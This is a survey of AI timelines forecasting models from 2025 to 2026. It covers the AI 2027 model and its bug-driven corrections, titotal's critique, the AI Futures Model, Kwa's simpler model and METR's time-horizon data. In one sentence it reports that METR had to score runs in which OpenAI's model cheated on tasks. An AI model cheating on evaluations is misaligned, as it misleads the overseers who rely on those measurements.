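Inferring the requirement for full automation from what AI can do today also relies on the task distribution that the critic questioned. In the original code, a gap of four orders of magnitude puts the requirement for full automation 5.4 orders above the requirement for 5% of tasks, and a gap of seven puts it 9.5 orders above. If AI has just reached the 5% mark, the two gaps give requirements for full automation that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and AI's success on the easy tasks is consistent with both.

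Epoch's GATE model followed in 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, groups it with Davidson's because both take the compute requirement from Cotra's method and then let automated research reduce the time needed to reach it. Both also divide hardware and software research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of them. If the two models give similar dates, the agreement is weak evidence for either, because an error in Cotra's method or in the assumed gap would affect both.

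## The AI 2027 timelines model and its correction, 2025

The timelines model that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025 uses a trend in measured performance, whereas Davidson's model and GATE depend on a guess about how much compute full automation needs. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

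In the AI 2027 story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler of the model's two versions gave a median of August 2027. After corrections, mostly from two outside critics, the median was November 2029.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler version, time-horizon extension, needs only a few inputs. The brackets give 80% intervals, and a year means 2,000 hours of work.

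| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
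| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times normal (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times normal (2 to 20) |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. The 3.5-month figure rests on few data points. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% of the probability goes to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

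Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, measured by how long the best engineers would take. For an extended version of METR's tests, he raised the requirement to ten years. Reaching that from a 15-minute horizon takes about 16 doublings, compared with about 10 for Jurkovic's requirement.

Each run of the simulation draws a set of inputs and calculates how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate current AI from a superhuman coder. It then works through those months at an increasing speed, because better AI accelerates algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for half of all progress in the model, and the other half comes from more compute, which AI does not accelerate. Finally, the program subtracts about a month because companies' internal systems are ahead of the ones they release.

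The second version, benchmarks and gaps, starts when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It estimates how long AI's time horizon will take to reach about 90 hours, then adds months for the remaining obstacles, such as huge codebases, vague instructions and projects that affect one another. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for the time horizon and 24.5 months for the remaining obstacles. The forecasting company FutureSearch used the same structure but estimated 12.7 months for the time horizon and about 62 for the obstacles. Its median forecast was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

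### Why the starting point hardly matters

Let *T* be the first doubling time and *d* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*t* = *T* + *T*(1 − *d*) + *T*(1 − *d*)² + … + *T*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* moves every term one place to the right. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels all but two terms and leaves *dt* = *T* − *T*(1 − *d*)ⁿ, so

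*t* = *T*[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] / *d*

The bracketed term is always less than 1, so *t* never exceeds *T*/*d*, however many doublings are needed. With *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.1, the limit is 45 months.

| Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Jurkovic) | 45 | 29 |
| 16 (Lifland) | 72 | 37 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 135 | 43 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree by a factor of about 80 on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. That makes a difference of 27 months if growth is exponential, but only about seven months if it is superexponential.

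The computational physicist titotal made this property central to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. The critique points out that the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years, whatever the starting horizon is. The formula stops making sense beyond that point, and entering 2030 gives a complex number.

A Reddit user tested the AI 2027 timelines model by changing its starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings. Those doublings would add 13 years under exponential growth but at most 16 months under superexponential growth. In the full simulation, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

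AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argues that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a less capable AI belongs further back on the same curve. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the test had broken the model, but thought this mattered little because the forecasters always started the model from a 15-minute horizon.

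What is held fixed also matters for realistic changes to the starting horizon. Suppose the true starting horizon is 7.5 minutes. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, Jurkovic's requirement is met 1.6 months later in the superexponential case. Moving back along the curve, as AI Futures Project recommends, makes the first doubling take five months and delays the result by five months. The longer delay is right for an AI at an earlier stage of the same trend. But if METR's tests overstate every AI's horizon by a factor of two, the measured doubling time stays the same, so the smaller delay applies.

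The limit *T*/*d* depends as strongly on *d* as on *T*. It falls from 90 months when *d* is 5% to 22.5 months when *d* is 20%. The April version fixed *d* at 10% in every superexponential run, and titotal considered *d* one of the most influential numbers in the model. A revision in May let it vary, which moved Lifland's median by only a month. This small shift doesn't show that *d* is unimportant, because letting an input vary on both sides of its old value can widen the range of dates without moving the median much.

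### The case for superexponential growth

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect superexponential growth: METR's trend had recently sped up, and longer tasks might require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. A note elsewhere in AI 2027 contains a guess that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal found that this roughly matches a 10% reduction per doubling but doubted the guess, arguing that an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year's job takes experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

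AI Futures Project also argued in a footnote that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this implies the opposite, that progress was slower than release dates suggest. If an older model was released seven months after training and a newer one after one month, their training finished six months further apart than their releases. AI Futures Project withdrew the argument, and also agreed that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and that its original reasoning was underdeveloped.

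It nevertheless concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument was that an AI better than human coders at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth cannot reach in finite time. METR's researchers had made the same point. titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a human given an enormous number of years could accomplish a great deal.

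Part of this disagreement is about definitions. AI Futures Project measures a task's length by the time humans take to do it, not by its difficulty. An AI therefore has an infinite horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that humans can do, even if it cannot solve other problems. The group accepts that the success rate might still fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon huge but finite.

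If the argument is right, growth must become faster than exponential at some point, but it need not have done so already, and each doubling need not be 10% shorter than the last. AI Futures Project's second argument, which is more relevant to the timing, is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, and that these carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. Lifland expected the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months.

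He also estimated how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for *d*. Comparing hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. Applied to the whole curve, those rates would put the limit at 64 and 15 months respectively. By his own estimates, the formula is too aggressive at short horizons and too cautious at long ones. He kept it because he had found nothing better that was equally simple.

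### Running the model backwards

The speed-up from AI-assisted research produced the clearest error. The code multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by

*V* = *m*₀(*m*₁/*m*₀)ˣ

where *m*₀ is the multiplier at the start, about 1.1, *m*₁ is the multiplier with a superhuman coder, and *x* is the share of the required progress already made. titotal ran this backwards to see what it implied about the past. It made progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. In 2022 the multiplier was below 1, which makes no sense if 1 means research without help from AI. The time horizons fitted badly as well, especially on the superexponential curve, which missed most of METR's past measurements.

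AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1, then add 1 back. With *m*₀ at 1.1 and *m*₁ at 8.5, the multiplier halfway to a superhuman coder should be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Since only half of progress speeds up, the overall pace at that point was 2.0 times normal instead of 1.4.

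If a superhuman coder is 60 months away (roughly Lifland's median) at the 2024 pace of progress, the faulty formula gives an arrival time of 31 months and the intended one gives 39. In the full simulation, fixing the bug moved the median arrival date nine months later.

The fix made the superexponential curve fit past measurements much better. The exponential curve fitted the three earliest points worse, because its 4.5-month doubling time is shorter than that of the long-run trend, a mismatch the bug had obscured. AI Futures Project says the good superexponential fit was largely luck, as nobody had tested it before publication. It also warns against relying on tests against past data, because the measurements are few and noisy and the earliest come from a different set of tasks.

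### Where the write-up and the code differed

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps version described fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would score 1.5, about the level of the best human. The fit gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027, but titotal found that the code never used the fit. The simulation instead drew from the forecasters' own ranges, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, then retracted the claim because a table listed them.

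The fit also needed an assumed maximum score, which Lifland and Jurkovic set at 2.0. They reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But they tested only maximums above 1.5. As titotal noted, AI would never reach the target with a maximum of 1.4, so the sensitivity test left out values that would have completely changed the result. AI Futures Project defended the assumed maximum, which was based on METR's estimates and on scores humans had already achieved. It agreed that the write-up should have been clearer, and that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose and remained mainly because the team was short of time.

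Another complaint concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed METR's measurements alongside a rising curve. The caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. Two of AI 2027's authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had meanwhile cited new results close to the curve as modest support for their forecast. AI Futures Project later found that the plotting code was also wrong. It apologised, but pointed out that the curve was above the model's typical path in 2025, so comparing the new results with the model's actual output would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines. The group thinks the results are much stronger evidence about the speed of doubling than about whether growth is superexponential.

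### Other curves through the same points

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' requirements.

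| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
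| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. The choice of curve moves the date by more than the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic does, and it also determines how much that disagreement matters. It makes no difference on the first curve and four years' difference on the fifth. AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

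### From August 2027 to November 2029

In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland revised the model in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, added 13 months. Lifland also let superexponential growth begin later in some runs, because he thought the case for it was stronger at long horizons. That added five months to the simpler version but took about a month off the benchmarks-and-gaps version, which starts from a longer horizon.

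Fixing titotal's bug accounts for the other nine months. Together, the changes lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It described the shift as substantial but normal for a young field, and maintained that the original model was not "bad".

The new median was well inside the original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039, so a reader planning around the whole range would have had less to revise than one who remembered only 2027. titotal thought even these wide ranges understated the uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project partly agreed.

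### Whether to publish a flawed model

titotal's strongest objection was to people making life decisions on the basis of "shoddy toy models". Before anyone relies on a model, titotal wants strong theoretical reasons for its structure or successful tests against data, and thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer another forecast, expecting that it would only encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

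AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Law school, for example, costs a lot up front and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is implicitly assuming that it is far off, while someone who avoids all such commitments is assuming that it may be near. The group added that "extreme uncertainty" does not settle which plans are robust, because a person who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years should plan differently from one who gives some weight to what AI companies' researchers expect. It argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

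Zvi took the same side and thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, but he accepted that the model needed more uncertainty in its inputs, which could make the dates earlier as well as later. The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Zvi answered that the critique was peer review, and better than a journal would have provided. But titotal had examined the model only because AI 2027 had become popular, and a bug in a less famous forecast might have gone unnoticed.

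titotal thought casual readers would take the model's graphs and code as signs of rigour. AI Futures Project denied having overclaimed but conceded that it could have communicated better. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces the replacement model, warns that no model deserves complete trust.

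FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* describes the ability to change the inputs as perhaps the best feature of such forecasts, but notes that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. The public code also allowed titotal to find an error that shifted the forecast by nine months, which would have been impossible with an unexplained guess.

It is harder to say whether the model was more accurate than judgement. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than the median from either version of his model, because he expected the factors he had left out of it to cause more delay than acceleration. The corrected median of November 2029 is much closer to 2030 than to August 2027. This is partly a coincidence, because his overall estimate allowed for factors such as politics and the wider economy, which the corrected model still leaves out.

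## The AI Futures Model and the shape of the time-horizon trend, 2025 to 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model to replace the AI 2027 timelines model. Its main forecast is the arrival date of an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the new model. He says that one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

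### From coding to research taste to takeoff

In its first stage, the model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It plots METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of release dates, and extends the curve to the horizon at which an AI could replace human coders. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an 80% time horizon of three years would be enough, while Eli Lifland's median estimate was 125 years.

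The model then simulates how quickly effective compute reaches that level. Software efficiency *S*, one of its two factors, grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × research effort

The higher β is, the more quickly further gains become harder to find. Research effort is the rate at which a project completes experiments multiplied by its research taste. Research taste is the project's skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. In the model's default settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher.

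AI coding speeds up experiments, but the model limits the benefit. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest, as in Davidson's model. Quadrupling the amount of parallel coding labour only about doubles its value, and experiments also need compute.

The second stage runs from the automated coder to an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so a project's average taste improves slowly at first and then faster. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This stage can take months, or progress can stall until more compute is available, depending partly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce.

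The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis with the model. As Kwa summarises it, the arrival date of an automated coder depends most on how superexponential the growth in time horizons is, followed by the current doubling time and the time horizon an automated coder needs. The length of takeoff depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The speed of research with unlimited coding labour is also influential, mainly because the forecasters are so uncertain about it. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

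### How much easier each doubling gets

When the doubling-difficulty parameter is 1, every doubling of the time horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% less progress than the one before, which produces the kind of superexponential curve that titotal criticised in the AI 2027 model. Kwa thinks researchers have defined time horizons too loosely to determine this parameter.

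His 2049 date comes from setting it to 1, but others who did the same got earlier dates. Kokotajlo got 2034, five years later than with his usual inputs, and 2030 when he also shortened the doubling time to about four months. Another user of the online version got 2042.

A simplified calculation, which leaves out any help from AI, shows how the other inputs can make such a difference. Suppose the 80% horizon is half an hour at the start of 2026, a working year is 2,000 hours, and progress runs at half speed after 2030 because compute grows more slowly. Reaching a horizon of three years takes 13.5 doublings, and reaching 125 years takes 18.9.

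| Growth in time horizons | Three-year requirement | 125-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 5.5 months, each later one 10% less | mid-2029 | end of 2029 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months until 2031 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |
| Every doubling takes 5.5 months until 2031 | mid-2033 | spring 2038 |

Raising the requirement from three years to 125 years delays the automated coder by about six months in the first row and five years in the last. The slowdown after 2030 does not affect the first row, because both dates in that row come before the slowdown. A one-at-a-time analysis with superexponential growth as its baseline would therefore make both the requirement and the later supply of compute look unimportant.

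Kokotajlo also doubted that he should keep the time horizon required for the automated coder fixed when he switched to exponential growth. The AI Futures Project had defended the idea of an infinite time horizon against titotal's criticism, but exponential growth never reaches one. Someone who expects exponential growth may therefore mean something different by "time horizon", and may need a different figure for the automated coder.

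Kwa found that raising the parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 also lengthened takeoff, the time from automated coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's builders tested whether this was because takeoff started later. Setting the parameter to 0.99 put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Restoring the parameter's original value and lengthening the doubling time to 9.5 months instead put them in December 2039 and February 2044, so takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. The builder concluded that the parameter affects takeoff mainly by delaying it until compute is growing more slowly.

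Some critics objected to plotting time horizons against effective compute. One argued that a straight line against calendar time would predict better until AI greatly speeds up research, and that the history of computer chips supports this. Another cited a comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues (2013), in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time. The two approaches give similar forecasts while investment grows steadily, but the forecasts diverge once that growth slows, which the AI Futures Model projects will happen.

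### Why the forecast moved by five years

With Lifland's median inputs, the simpler version of the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. The AI Futures Model predicts the same milestone in December 2031. Its median case is also superexponential, so its builders compared it with the January 2027 date and divided the five-year difference as follows.

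| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first delay came from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The model's developers said improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

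The two-year delay came partly from diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would improve twice as fast forever. In the new equation, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of software efficiency at first, but the faster gains use up the easy improvements sooner. If effort otherwise grows at a steady percentage rate, growth eventually returns to its old rate. With β at 0.5, software ends up four times as efficient as it would have been without the doubling.

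The rest of the two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. The bug that titotal found explains about half of the drop, and replacing an overly optimistic method of filling in the intermediate values explains the other half.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's dates using their own judgement. Lifland added about a year and a half for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data, and Kokotajlo added a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views moved gradually. They also changed the website's default inputs from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion, and that change alone gave visitors an earlier date.

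### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa's model, published in February 2026, does not use time horizons. It predicts the share *f* of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, from two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ( *v* × [log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*] )

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so AI never automates every task. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when *f* rises from 50% to 99%, each remaining task gets 50 times as much human labour. The parameter α determines how much that speeds up research.

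| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |

Kwa calls these ranges "basically educated guesses". He drew the inputs independently and got a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. For his sensitivity analysis, he plotted how the median date changes across one input's range while the others vary at random. This improves on one-at-a-time analysis because the result reflects many settings of the other inputs.

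The two inputs that delay automation most are 1/*v* and β. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*), which is about 1,000 at the low end of the range for 1/*v* and 240 million at the high end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, its starting rate in the model, this would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, keeping software progress at the same rate takes eight times as much research input if β is 0.3 and a thousand times as much if β is 1.

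Labour's share has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly. Even the influential inputs move the date by only a few years. The date is 2034 when β is 0.9, and it reaches 2036 only when 1/*v* exceeds 3.6. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain. The forecast is this certain partly because some inputs are the same in every run. Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties, yet every run starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. If it grew threefold, the rate in Crox's figures, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and any given increase in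 effective compute would take about 25% longer. Every run also uses the same forecasts for staff and compute.

The two models give similar dates, which shows that the forecast changes little when the model is greatly simplified, but this agreement is weak independent support for the forecast. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and Kwa took some of his assumptions from other timelines models.

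Kwa wanted forecasters to rely less on time horizons and more on uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's output. He argued that early uplift figures were already evidence against dates as late as 2049. In his model, an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean that AI had automated 37.5% of the work. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising quickly along an S-shaped curve and at that pace would reach 95% in about four years. Kwa expected it to reach that level before about 2045 even with slower growth in compute.

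That calculation depends heavily on the earlier figure. If AI had already automated 30% of the work at the start of 2025, the same method gives about ten years instead of four. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about uplift or the shape of the automation curve to draw a confident conclusion.

### Measuring the doubling time

The current doubling time depends on which data METR includes, even though it seems to be the best-measured input to the AI Futures Model. In January 2026, METR (2026) retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from half an hour to three years at each new rate.

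| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Wait at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 7.3 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.9 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.3 years |

The choice of starting year changes the wait by four years. Changing the tasks shortens it by a little over a year for models released since 2023, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

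The longest tasks are the most important for recent models and the hardest to measure. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range equal to six months of progress at the 89-day doubling time. Kokotajlo pointed out that METR's human testers tended to be more skilled on the longer tasks, and that its curve-fitting method can lower a model's horizon when the model improves on some tasks.

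In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. In June, METR calculated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using three ways of scoring runs in which the model had cheated, but did not consider the figures robust. The horizon is longer when those runs count as successes than when they count as failures.

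Even one-year forecasts depend on which growth rate a forecaster uses. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied the 50% horizon would grow from about five hours to somewhat under 20 by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher thought their forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. With the 89-day doubling time, five hours would become about 85 in a year.

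*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster rate to companies rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when this training takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December. He noted that progress had also sped up on benchmarks that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, which made the recent acceleration weaker evidence for a superexponential trend in time horizons.

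### The forecasts of April and August 2026

By April, the faster rate had led to earlier forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

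In the simplified superexponential calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, and his lower requirement brings it forward by less than two more months. Under exponential growth, the lower requirement would bring it forward by about six months.

In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different forecasts. The group added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift.

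A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If *U*₀ is the present uplift, *U* the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

*t* = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The table changes one input at a time to another value the group discusses.

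| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the bottom of that range | 44 months |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from adjusted survey results | 15 months |

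The requirement that dominated the disagreement over time horizons now matters much less, and present uplift, which is hard to measure, matters more. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its range is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in its study. METR adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to compare how long tasks take.

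Coding uplift also overstates the speed-up in research as a whole. In a July note, METR (2026) combines coding with other work using a standard economic formula that raises each kind of output to the power of its share of researchers' time. If coding takes half of their time and AI does not help with the rest, a twentyfold coding uplift makes research only 4.5 times as productive.

For the revenue method, the group fitted annual revenue to AI capability and guessed how much the leading company would earn when an automated coder arrived. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, about a year's progress. The group expected growth to slow and used a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

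Kokotajlo chose the inputs before calculating the results, and he became slightly more confident when the three methods gave similar dates. But the methods share the model's assumptions about future compute, staff and software progress, so an error in any of those would shift all three dates. The group also admits that existing views may have influenced its choice of inputs, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his.

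Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. The group estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo moved his forecast a month earlier.

The August forecasts were slightly earlier overall than April's, but the group had also clarified the question. The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Some forecasters had already assumed this, so part of any change since earlier forecasts may reflect the new definition. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's builders, thought the model's forecasts were too confident even with his own inputs. He lowered the probability that an automated coder would exist by January 2030 from 70% to 60%,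 and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything were no closer together, although Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had affected the forecasts. It had not, because the model already assumes companies will release more powerful systems every few months. AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast by early October.

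## Whether AI research can speed itself up: estimates near a threshold, 2025 to 2026

In the models of Davidson, Kwa and the AI Futures Project, AI systems help to improve AI software. If the supply of hardware stopped growing, progress would accelerate if the returns to software research, *r*, were above 1 and slow if they were below 1. Here *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Most published estimates of *r* are near 1, with ranges that include values above and below it.

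Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the threshold from a standard economic equation for the production of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is software efficiency and *E* is research labour. As in the AI Futures Model, β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher λ is, the more an increase in labour speeds up progress. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, where *c* is a constant:

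(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since *r* = λ/β, the threshold is *r* = 1.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI and use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which make *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, with β kept at 1.01.

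| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never happens | never happens |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | about 10²⁰-fold | 10 years |
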